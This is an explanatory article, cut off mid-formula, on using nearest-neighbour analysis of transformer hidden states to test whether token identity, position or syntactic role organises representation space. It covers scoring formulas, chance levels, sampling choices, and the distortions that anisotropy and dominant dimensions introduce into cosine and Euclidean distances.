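# Nearest-neighbour analysis of hidden states: testing whether token identity, position or syntactic role organises a model's representation space

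## Hidden states and what their nearest neighbours can show

Nearest-neighbour analysis of hidden states is a method from interpretability research, the study of how trained models work. A language model turns every word or word piece of a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector many times before it makes a prediction. The analysis takes a large collection of these vectors, finds the few that lie closest to each one, and counts how often the words behind them share a property such as spelling, place in the sentence or grammatical role. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is a technical introduction to interpretability methods for models that generate text.

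### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens. A token can be a whole word or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a piece of one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as a worked example, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most of the late-2026 models in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of designs, have between 115,000 and 250,000. An entry in the vocabulary is a word type, and one appearance of it in a text is an occurrence. For example, "on the table lay the key" contains two occurrences of the type "the".

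Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a new one of the same length. A hidden state is the vector for one token occurrence at one layer. GPT-2 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 13,000 vectors, including the starting ones.

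A layer works in two steps. The first is attention, which brings material from other tokens into a token's vector. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for each token. For token $i$ it compares the query with the key of every token $j$ by a dot product, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one:

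$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The output $o_i$ is thus a weighted average of the values. The layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the model of Vaswani and colleagues), merges their outputs and adds the result to token $i$'s existing vector. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer again adds the result to that vector. Normalisation steps, whose placement varies between designs, keep the numbers in a workable range.

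The feed-forward step processes each vector separately, so in this design only attention can make one token's vector depend on another token. If the hidden state of "bank" reflects the word before it, that information came through attention. Some newer designs also mix tokens in other ways. For example, Olala v1.0 Mini, a November 2026 model in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, uses attention in only 7 of its 36 layers and a different mixing mechanism, Mamba-3, in the other 29.

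"The hidden state at layer 7" is also ambiguous, because a vector can be taken from several points inside a layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) distinguish eight such points, from the first normalisation to the final addition. They trained classifiers on vectors from each point, and for language models the output of the second normalisation step, at 60% of the model's depth, beat the output of the last layer in a majority of evaluations. They averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a text before classifying it, so the result doesn't carry over directly to neighbours of single tokens, but it is still a good reason to state where the vectors come from. The usual choice is the output of the whole layer, which is what "hidden state" means below.

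Even the number of layers can now be ambiguous. GLM-5.4, another November 2026 entry in the gallery, has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, for a total of 106 layer applications per token. Tencent's Hy4 has four parallel streams of vectors where older designs have one, so an analyst has to decide which stream or combination of streams counts as the hidden state.

### What the starting vector holds

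The starting vector always contains a token embedding, a learned vector that is the same for every occurrence of a word type. Models differ in how they handle position. Attention by itself ignores word order because it computes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a second vector to the embedding, using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to give each position a different pattern. BERT and GPT also add a position vector but learn its values in training, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) recounts.

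In these designs, the starting vector of word $w$ at position $i$ is $e_w + p_i$. Two occurrences of the same word at positions $i$ and $j$ then differ by $p_i - p_j$, and two different words $w$ and $v$ at the same position differ by $e_w - e_v$. The arrangement of the space before the first layer therefore depends on which of these differences tends to be longer. Since the starting vector contains both token identity and position, one can trace how each changes through the layers.

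Rotary position embedding, proposed in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), applies position inside attention instead of adding it to the starting vector. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls it the predominant method. It rotates the query of the token at position $m$ and the key of the token at position $n$ through angles proportional to $m$ and $n$. Rotating two vectors by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the attention weight only through the offset $m - n$. The formulas in *Translution* (2025) show that the input is the token embedding alone and that the values are not rotated.

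In a rotary model, every occurrence of "the" starts from the same vector, so the distance between any two occurrences is zero and position cannot group anything before the first layer. In higher layers, the rotation changes how much information passes from one token to another, but it does not add position to the information itself. Position can still affect the hidden states in these layers. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) points out that attention restricted to earlier tokens is sensitive to order even without any position encoding. The first token can average only over itself, while the hundredth can average over a hundred tokens, and a trained model could use that difference.

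Older neighbour studies examined models that encode position differently from current ones. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, lists the move from absolute to rotary positions among the modest refinements since GPT-2. The change is probably modest for most purposes, but it matters when testing whether position organises the space, because the starting vector no longer combines a position embedding with the token embedding. BERT-like models have made the same move. *NE-BERT* (2026), for example, a model for nine languages of Northeast India, adopts an existing 22-layer rotary design. Many of the newest models in the *LLM Architecture Gallery* use rotary encoding in the layers that attend only to a short window of text and no position encoding in the layers that attend to all of it. A few models in the gallery also include n-gram embeddings, which look up a vector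 for a short run of tokens. Where that vector is part of the input, the starting vector depends on more than one token.

### Encoders, decoders and the three objectives

Two models with identical layers can arrange their hidden states differently, because the arrangement also depends on which tokens each state can draw on and on the training objective.

In an encoder, each token can draw on the whole text, while in a decoder it can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model sets the attention weights of all later tokens to zero. (The decoder of a translation model also attends to the encoder's output, but decoder language models such as GPT-2 lack this step.) In a decoder, the hidden states of "play" in "they play chess" and "they play outside" are identical at every layer, since the tokens up to that point are the same. In an encoder, they can differ from the first layer on.

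*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compared three training objectives, which most later discussion refers to by their abbreviations.

Language modelling (LM) is the prediction of the next token from those before it. The model predicts it from the top-layer state of the most recent token. In "the keys are on the table", the model has to predict "are" from the top-layer state of "keys", and the identity of the current token matters only as far as it helps with that prediction.

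BERT is trained with masked language modelling (MLM). Training selects 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of those with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model must predict the original token at each selected position from the top-layer state there, using context on both sides. The top-layer state at "keys" should therefore identify "keys". *Language Model Behavior* (2023) distinguishes masked from autoregressive models, and notes that other studies call them bidirectional and unidirectional.

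Machine translation (MT) trains an encoder and a decoder together on pairs of sentences. Voita and colleagues analysed the encoder. The decoder draws on all the encoder states, so no single state has to yield an output word. A state is useful if it preserves what the translation will need, which may well include the exact word and its position.

All three of their models start from the same kind of vector, a token embedding plus a position embedding. They expected the training objective to determine which parts of that vector the higher layers keep and what replaces the rest. They tested this partly with neighbour counts.

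### Closeness as evidence

The nearest neighbours of a hidden state are the $k$ states closest to it at the same layer, under some chosen distance. If a property organises the space, tokens with the same value of it lie close together, so most of a state's nearest neighbours will share its value.

Six points on a plane are enough to show this. The property of interest is part of speech, a word's grammatical class, such as noun or verb. The table uses two English words that can be either, with three occurrences of each, and three of the six occurrences are nouns and three are verbs. The last two columns count how many of a point's two nearest neighbours are the same word and how many have the same part of speech.

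| Point | Occurrence | Part of speech | Place | Two nearest | Same word | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the *play* ended | noun | (1, 1) | B, F | 1 | 2 |
| B | a *play* by Ibsen | noun | (1, 2) | A, F | 1 | 2 |
| C | they *play* chess | verb | (6, 1) | D, E | 0 | 2 |
| D | they *work* late | verb | (6, 2) | C, E | 1 | 2 |
| E | we *work* at home | verb | (7, 1) | C, D | 1 | 2 |
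| F | the *work* is hard | noun | (2, 1) | A, B | 0 | 2 |

All 12 neighbours match in part of speech, but only 4 match in word. Among the five other points, each point has exactly two with its own word and two with its own part of speech, so the difference comes entirely from where the points lie.

If C and F trade places, the three occurrences of "play" sit together on the left and the three of "work" on the right. The counts reverse, so that 12 of 12 neighbours share the word and 4 of 12 share the part of speech. The two arrangements could be the same six occurrences at two layers of one model, and an analyst who saw only the counts could tell that the organising property had changed between them. This makes the method useful for real hidden states, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to inspect by eye.

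The counts in the toy example depend only on which points are nearest, so they describe the arrangement close to each state but not how far apart the groups are. Moving the right-hand group a thousand units further away would change none of them. The example clearly distinguishes grouping by word from grouping by part of speech because "play" and "work" can each be a noun or a verb. If each word had only one part of speech, grouping by word would also produce perfect agreement in part of speech.

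Researchers used lists of nearest neighbours to show what static word embeddings had captured before anyone applied them to hidden states. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, credit this earlier use to papers by Mikolov and colleagues from 2013 and by Pelevina and colleagues from 2016. A static embedding gives each word type a single vector whatever its context, so each type has one neighbour list, which tends to reflect the word's dominant sense. Ghader and Monz applied the method to hidden states, where every occurrence has its own list. In their illustration, two occurrences of "deregulation" have different neighbours. They knew of no earlier work that had compared the hidden states of translation encoders with word embeddings in this way, and they checked the neighbours against dictionary relations and parse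 trees. In the same year, Voita and colleagues counted the neighbours that share a given property and followed that count through the layers of their three models. A plain-language companion page, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, describes the aim as finding how far a property is "defining for ordering token occurrences in the representation space".

Both 2019 papers contrast their method with probing, in which researchers train a classifier on a frozen model's vectors to find out whether a property can be read out of them. Nearest-neighbour analysis uses no trained classifier and tests whether the property determines which states are close to each other. The two methods can give different results because a classifier can rely on a direction that contributes almost nothing to the distances between states.

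## Choosing the tokens, counting agreement and setting the chance level

A nearest-neighbour analysis takes six steps:

1. Collect occurrences of the chosen words, preferably from text outside the model's training data.
2. Label each occurrence with its value of the property under test, such as its word type, position or part of speech.
3. Run the model on the whole sentences and store the hidden state of each occurrence at every layer.
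4. At one layer, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each state within the candidate pool, which is the set of states that may count as neighbours.
5. Score how well the neighbours' labels match the state's own label, and average over all states.
6. Compare the average with the chance level, the score that randomly drawn neighbours would get.

Repeating steps 4 to 6 at each layer gives a curve that shows how much the property matters across the model. The height of the curve depends on the sample as well as the model, so most of the decisions below are about which tokens to sample.

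### The models and data of the 2019 study

The study by Voita and colleagues is a good example because they held almost everything constant except the training objective. Their LM, MLM and MT models shared one architecture, with six layers, eight attention heads and hidden states of 512 numbers, started from the same parameter values and trained on the same sentences. One remaining difference was that the MLM model trained for a million steps, while the other two trained until they stopped improving.

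The text consisted of 5.8 million English-German and 40.8 million English-French sentence pairs from a public translation competition. The LM and MLM models used only the English half. Voita and colleagues set aside 2.8 million of the English-French pairs and used their English sentences for the analysis. They repeated their experiments with training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million pairs and with different random starting values, and report the same findings throughout. Their published curves come from the models trained on the full English-German set.

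For most tests, they drew 100 word types at random from the 5,000 most frequent in a vocabulary of about 32,000 and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. This gives 100,000 hidden states for each layer of each model.

The token identity test uses a separate pool for each word. Each pool holds 1,000 occurrences of the word and 9,000 occurrences of the ten words closest to it in the model's embedding table. For example, "is", "are", "was" and "were" lie close together in the embeddings of all three models, so the pool for "is" is full of words that the model could plausibly confuse with it.

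The paper leaves some details unclear. Its body describes 100 word types, but its appendix refers to "200 groups" of representations, although one group per word would give only 100. The number of groups affects only the precision of the result. The paper uses the five nearest neighbours for position but does not give $k$ for identity. Neither the paper nor its companion page, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, specifies the distance measure. Anyone repeating the study would have to guess it, and that choice can change which states count as neighbours.

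### Three scores

Let $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of state $i$, $y_i$ its label and $N$ the number of states scored. Neighbour agreement is the average share of neighbours with the same label:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_k(i)}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_i]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_i]$ equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. A state never counts as its own neighbour. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) used this score to follow 90,000 images through a 152-layer image classifier, and *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applied it to transformers.

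An average agreement score can hide a split between states with very low scores and states with very high ones, so it helps to plot the individual scores as well. At layer 151 of the image classifier, Doimo and colleagues found that some images had almost no neighbours of their own class, while others had almost only neighbours of their own class.

Agreement suits labels that either match or don't. For a numerical property such as position, neighbours at places 6 and 7 are a near miss that agreement would count as a failure. The mean difference avoids this. With $p_i$ for the position of occurrence $i$ in its sentence, it is

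$$D_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_k(i)}|p_i-p_j|$$

If a word is at position 6 and its five nearest neighbours are at positions 3, 5, 5, 8 and 12, the differences are 3, 1, 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 2.6. Low values of this score mean that position organises the space, whereas agreement scores show organisation when they are high. Voita and colleagues used this score and compared each occurrence of a word only with other occurrences of the same word.

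The third score needs no labels. It compares the neighbour lists that the same item has in two spaces $a$ and $b$, which can be two layers of one model:

$$O_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

An overlap of 1 means that every item kept all its neighbours, and 0 means that no item kept any. Ghader and Monz used this kind of score to compare each hidden state's list of neighbours with that of the word's embedding. This comparison requires reducing the occurrences in the hidden state's list to their word types.

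One of the two spaces can come from outside the model's layers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, repeatedly asked eight language models which two of 16 nouns were most related to a given noun. They used the answers to compute similarities among 5,000 nouns, then compared the resulting neighbour lists with those from the hidden states.

### The chance level

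Suppose a share $p_c$ of the states in the pool has label $c$. A randomly chosen state has that label with probability $p_c$, and a randomly drawn neighbour has it too with probability close to $p_c$. Both have it with probability $p_c^2$, and adding up over all labels gives the chance level. The exact version, with $n_c$ states of label $c$, takes account of the fact that a state cannot be its own neighbour:

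$$C = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1} \approx \sum_c p_c^2$$

If three labels cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the tokens, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. The value of $k$ doesn't affect this level, because each random neighbour has the same probability of matching.

In small samples, the exact chance level differs noticeably from the sum of squares. In the toy example with "play" and "work", the sum of squares is 50% for both properties, but the exact chance level is two in five, or 40%. So in the first arrangement, agreement in part of speech was far above chance, and agreement in word, at 33%, was slightly below it.

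The formula assumes that the analyst scores every state in the pool. In the identity test of Voita and colleagues, only the 1,000 occurrences of the main word are scored, and the other 9,000 states serve only as candidate neighbours. Each scored state has 9,999 candidates, of which 999 are the same word, so chance is 999/9,999, or about 10%. A score of 30% in that pool would mean that the same word appears among the neighbours three times as often as expected by chance.

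The chance level for the mean difference in position is the average difference between all pairs in the pool. If positions were spread evenly from 1 to 30, it would be about 10 places. Real samples are less even, because every sentence has a first position but few have a thirtieth, and some words tend to occur near one end of the sentence. The chance level should therefore be calculated from the actual positions of each word.

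The chance level for list overlap is $k/M$, the average fraction shared by two random lists of $k$ items drawn from $M$ candidates. Schiekiera and colleagues found that the overlap between hidden states and forced choices rose from 0.20 at $k=5$ to 0.29 at $k=200$. With 4,999 candidates per noun, however, chance rises from 0.001 to 0.04 over the same range, so the overlap falls relative to chance, from about 200 times the chance level to about seven times.

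Shuffling the labels among the occurrences and rescoring also gives the chance level, for any score. The shuffle has to break the link between states and labels completely. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell function words (such as determiners) from content words (such as nouns), using measurements of each token's neighbourhood across the layers. As a control, they shuffled the features within each token. Guessing gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, but the control reached 0.62 with features from four models and 0.71 with those from ModernBERT alone. The shuffled features evidently still carried some information about the labels, probably because reordering a token's own features leaves their average unchanged. Shuffling the labels across tokens would have removed that information.

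### Choosing the candidates

Two pools with the same chance level can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the pool for "is" contained ten random words such as "Tuesday" and "steel" in place of "are" and "was". Chance would still be 10%, but agreement would stay high even in a layer that had lost most of the distinction between forms of "to be", because that layer would still separate "is" from "Tuesday".

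Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) used easy pools in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a noun in the fourth sentence, passed them to Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer decoder, and stored the state of that noun. Each pool contained 10,000 states, and the number of different nouns varied from 1 to 10,000. Agreement in word type was close to 100% through the early and middle layers, but in the most varied pools it fell to 20–40% in the last layers. They put chance at about $1/n$ for $n$ different nouns, which is accurate when each noun occurs many times but twice the exact value when each occurs only twice.

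A score near 100% at most layers confirms that occurrences of a noun stay closer to each other than to random other nouns. It can't show whether the states gradually lose finer distinctions in those layers, because the score could stay near 100% despite the loss. The pools of Voita and colleagues are much better suited to that question, but their ten competing words come from each model's own embedding table, so the test differs slightly between the three models. Comparing the shapes of the models' curves is therefore safer than comparing their heights.

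The pool also has to contain the neighbours that the hypothesis predicts. Vallisa and colleagues tested whether a determiner moves away from other determiners and towards its noun. They searched for neighbours among all the tokens of a document, then averaged the results for each part of speech. If they had searched only among determiners, no nouns could have appeared as neighbours, and they could not have detected the move. They used 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words and averaged the results across documents. The drawback of this design is that natural text determines the mix of words, so common words and common grammatical classes fill much of each pool.

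Frequency limits are one way to control the mix of tokens. Ghader and Monz computed neighbours only for tokens that occurred between 10 and 2,000 times in their 100,000 held-out sentences. The lower limit ensures that each word has other occurrences to be near, and the upper limit keeps words like "the" from dominating the average. Osman and colleagues required at least 300 occurrences. Such limits narrow what the results cover, because a finding about the 5,000 most frequent types may not hold for rare ones.

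Balancing the number of types matters most when an analyst compares grammatical classes. Osman and colleagues used distances between neighbours to estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the states vary. In a sample with more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. When they reduced both classes to 25 types with 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher dimension. Any neighbour score that depends on how often a word repeats in the pool can mislead in the same way.

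### How many neighbours

A small $k$ describes the immediate surroundings of a state but makes each state's score coarse, since with $k=5$ it can take only six values. A large $k$ smooths the scores and reaches further out. Beyond a certain size it also makes full agreement impossible. If a word has $m$ occurrences in the pool, each of them has at most $m-1$ neighbours of the same type, so agreement cannot exceed

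$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{m-1}{k}\right)$$

One of Osman and colleagues' pools contains 1,000 nouns that occur ten times each. With $k=128$, at most 9 of the 128 neighbours can be the same noun, so even a perfectly grouped space would score 7%. They avoided this problem by setting $k$ to $m-1$, where $m$ is the number of occurrences per noun. Voita and colleagues used 1,000 occurrences per word, which allows any $k$ up to 999.

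Doimo and colleagues set $k$ to a tenth of the class size, or 30 neighbours for 300 images per class, and found their results stable over a wide range of $k$. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same rule and also reports stable results. The general trend in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* doesn't depend on $k$ either.

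However, the results can change with $k$. Schiekiera and colleagues also asked their models for free associations and compared the neighbour lists from those answers with the hidden states. At $k=5$, the overlap was 0.18 for free associations and 0.20 for forced choices. The free-association overlap was highest at $k=5$, while the forced-choice overlap kept rising to 0.29 at $k=200$. A reader who saw only the smallest $k$ would think the two kinds of answer were almost equally close to the hidden states. Reporting several values of $k$ takes little extra computation, because one sorted list of neighbours serves for all of them.

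### Split words and wrong labels

Grammatical labels apply to whole words, but a rare word may consist of several tokens. Ghader and Monz tagged and parsed their sentences before splitting the words, then gave every piece the label of its word. This keeps all the hidden states, but pieces of the same word always share a label. If they are also close neighbours, they raise agreement without providing evidence that grammar organises the space. Excluding pieces of the same occurrence of a word from each other's neighbour lists prevents this.

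Schiekiera and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states of a word's pieces. This gives one vector per word, but the model never computed that vector. For a decoder, the last piece's state is often a reasonable alternative, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole word. Dropping split words is simpler still, but it removes mainly rare words.

The labels usually come from another program, such as a tagger. If the tagger mislabels 5% of tokens at random, two tokens of the same true class will both have the right label only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so even perfect grouping would score around 90%.

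Real errors are less random than that. Voita and colleagues used a tagger that takes its input from ELMo, an earlier language model, to assign CCG supertags, which are detailed grammatical labels for what a word combines with on its left and right. If such a tagger and the model under study mix up the same sentences, their errors coincide and agreement goes up. Rescoring a sample with hand-assigned labels would show how large the effect is.

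Osman and colleagues reduced tagging noise by keeping only words that their tagger marked as nouns at least 80% of the time. This filter makes sense for a study of nouns, but in a test of part of speech it would remove many words like "play" and "work", which the test needs most.

### Neighbours from the same text, and the margin of error

Tokens from the same document share a topic, a style and often whole phrases, and tokens from the same sentence also share much of their context through attention. They may be neighbours for those reasons alone. If their labels also tend to match, as when an article repeats a name twenty times, the measured agreement between neighbours' labels rises.

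Whether to exclude neighbours from the same document depends on the question. A test of whether nouns are close together across a whole language should exclude them and recompute chance from the remaining candidates. Vallisa and colleagues needed to keep them because a determiner and its noun occur in the same sentence.

In a decoder, all texts that open with "The" share the same first hidden state at every layer. These duplicates are at distance zero from each other and agree in word and position. Voita and colleagues' LM processes sentences one at a time, so duplicates arise for any word that often begins a sentence. Keeping one copy of each identical beginning solves this problem. Osman and colleagues placed their target nouns after three full sentences of context, which makes identical beginnings unlikely.

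Shared context also affects the margin of error. A sample of 100,000 hidden states from only 100 word types gives a less precise estimate than its size suggests. If agreement averages 50% and varies between word types with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error over the 100 types is 2 points. Treating the 100,000 states as independent, with one neighbour each, would give 0.16 points, which is far too small.

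Neighbour lists also overlap. In one middle layer of their image classifier, Doimo and colleagues found that a single image appeared in the lists of 75,663 of the 90,000 images, so one unusual state can affect thousands of scores.

The better procedure is to compute a score for each word type or document and then resample whole types or documents. The resampling should use the finished scores, not the states, because a state drawn twice would have its own copy as its nearest neighbour.

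The unit to resample depends on what the claim covers. Osman and colleagues drew four samples of sentences for each pool but kept the nouns the same, and their estimates of intrinsic dimension hardly varied. This suggests that other sentences would have given the same result, but the effect of changing the nouns remains untested. Retraining with new random starting values, as Voita and colleagues did, measures the variation between models, which resampling text can't do.

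### Looking up neighbours with exBERT

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) is an interactive tool for inspecting single tokens in this way. The user types a sentence, selects a token and a layer, and can replace the token with BERT's mask symbol. The tool then searches an annotated corpus for the 50 most similar hidden states, shows the sentences they come from, and draws histograms of the matched tokens' parts of speech and grammatical relations. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the tool gives each piece the word's labels. It leaves out the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of the input, which have no grammatical label. It can also search by the output of selected attention heads.

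Their example uses *The Wizard of Oz* as the corpus and masks "escape" in the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". In an early layer, the nearest states belong mostly to punctuation marks and determiners. Some verbs appear at layer 5, and verbs mostly dominate from layer 6 on. At the last layer, the matches are again verbs, and the candidates for the masked word include "see", "hear" and "breathe".

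The histograms have no chance level, which matters for the early layer. Hoover and colleagues point out that punctuation and determiners are the most common tokens in English, so a search that returned random tokens from the book would produce a similar histogram. The verbs at later layers are more informative, but they come from one masked word and one book. Repeating the search for several hundred masked verbs, and comparing the share of verbs among the matches with their share in the book, would show whether the search returns verbs more often than chance.

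## Choosing a distance and correcting its distortions

A neighbour list depends on the distance measure as well as the sample. The two common measures, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, can select different neighbours from the same hidden states. Both have weaknesses that can reverse a result.

### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

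$$d(x,y)=\|x-y\|, \qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. One identity connects the two measures:

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos(x,y)$$

If all candidate vectors have the same length, their Euclidean distance from a given query depends only on the cosine, so the two measures rank them identically. Cosine therefore gives the same order as Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to unit length, as Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) point out in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*.

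Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours when vectors differ in length. For the state (2, 0) and the candidates (10, 0) and (2, 1), the cosines are 1 and 0.89, so (10, 0) is nearest by cosine. The Euclidean distances are 8 and 1, so (2, 1) is nearest by Euclidean distance. One argument for cosine is that many models normalise a vector before each attention and feed-forward step, which removes most differences in length. Euclidean distance makes more sense if length may reflect the property being tested.

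### Anisotropy

A representation space is anisotropic if its vectors favour some directions. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two randomly chosen states would be about zero. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, and found it was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12.

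Anisotropy makes a raw cosine hard to interpret. An average cosine of 0.95 between occurrences of a word seems high, but if random words average 0.99, the occurrences are further apart than random words. Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average at each layer from his similarity scores. This correction helps when comparing layers, but it leaves every neighbour list unchanged because it subtracts the same amount from every pair in a layer.

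A small example shows why the lists can be sound even when the average is extreme. Let A = (100, 1, 0) and B = (100, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.9999, because both have 100 in the first dimension. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. (Any two different vectors give −1 after subtracting their own mean, so in practice the mean must come from a large sample.)

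The state C = (100, 0.9, 0.1) differs only slightly from A. Even without correction, its cosine with A is 0.999999, higher than B's 0.9999, so C is the nearer neighbour. C is also nearer in Euclidean distance, at 0.14 compared with 1.41 for B. A high average cosine puts the similarities in a narrow range but does not by itself change which state is nearest.

In 16-bit arithmetic, both cosines round to 1 and their order is lost, so the calculation needs higher precision. A very large shared component also makes the cosine order follow the Euclidean distances between the remaining parts of the vectors, so subtracting the mean can still change the order of the neighbours if those parts differ in length.

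### Dominant dimensions

The large value in the example was harmless because all three vectors shared it. A dominant dimension that varies between tokens can change which vector is nearest. If we replace C with D = (20, 1, 0), B becomes A's nearer neighbour, even though D matches A exactly in the two small dimensions. D's cosine with A is 0.9992, while B's is 0.9999.

Subtracting the mean of A, B and D doesn't help, because the first dimension still varies far more than the others. Standardisation, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, puts the three dimensions on the same scale:

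| Treatment | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and D | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9999 | 0.9992 | B |
| Mean subtracted | 0.9986 | −0.9996 | B |
| Standardised | −0.58 | 0.00 | D |

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine is a sum in which dimension $i$ contributes $x_i y_i / (\|x\|\,\|y\|)$, so they could calculate each dimension's share of the average cosine over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of the average. In GPT-2's last layer, the top three contributed 97%. After they removed five dimensions, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, so most of the anisotropy came from very few dimensions.

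A dimension with a constant value could produce such a share without affecting any neighbours, so Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the top dimensions, recalculated the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one dimension and keeping the other 767 left only 4.6% explained. In layer 11 of GPT-2, removing one dimension left 97% explained, but removing three left 35%. They did not count neighbours, but similarities that change this much will almost certainly produce different neighbour lists.

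Euclidean distance has the same weakness. The average squared difference between random tokens in one dimension is twice that dimension's variance, so each dimension's share of the average squared distance equals its share of the total variance. If 767 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 30, that one accounts for 54% of the average squared distance.

Whether a few dimensions distort cosine similarity or Euclidean distance more depends on the layer. With the top dimension removed from BERT's last layer, the remaining dimensions explained 21% of the variation in cosine similarity but 99% of the variation in Euclidean distance. With three dimensions removed from GPT-2's layer 9, the rest explained 49% of the variation in cosine similarity and 0.2% in Euclidean distance. These comparisons are reliable only for BERT and GPT-2, because the published Euclidean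 figures for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine figures to three decimals at every layer, which looks like a copying error.

The dominant dimensions often separated full stops or the first token of the input from everything else. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens from different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for other pairs. A test of position could therefore give a strong result that reflects only first tokens. The dominant dimensions also hid word identity in the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Occurrences of the same word looked no more alike there than random words until Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dimensions.

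They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect on the predictions. Neighbour lists can therefore reflect dimensions that hardly affect the model's output.

### Vector length and depth

Each layer adds its outputs to the existing vector, so vectors tend to get longer with depth. If the additions had equal lengths and unrelated directions, length would grow with the square root of their number, so a hundred additions would produce a vector ten times as long as a single addition. Additions that point the same way would lengthen it faster.

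If every token's vector grows by the same factor, the neighbour lists within a layer don't change, because all distances grow by that factor too. But raw Euclidean distances from different layers are then no longer comparable. Dividing each distance by the average distance between random pairs at the same layer corrects this. Neighbour agreement doesn't need the correction, and neither do measures based on neighbour order, such as the one Vallisa and colleagues used to compare layers.

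Uneven growth is more of a problem. An unusually long state has a large Euclidean distance from nearly every other state, including shorter ones that point the same way. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report that lengths vary widely in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, so they repeated their study of arithmetic with every vector scaled to unit length, and again with the output direction of the answer token removed.

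Length and direction can also change in ways that cancel out. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared intermediate states with the final states of the same texts and with 1,023 final states from other contexts. Let $r$ be the length of an intermediate state, $R$ the length of its own final state and $c$ the cosine between them. The distance in units of $R$ is then

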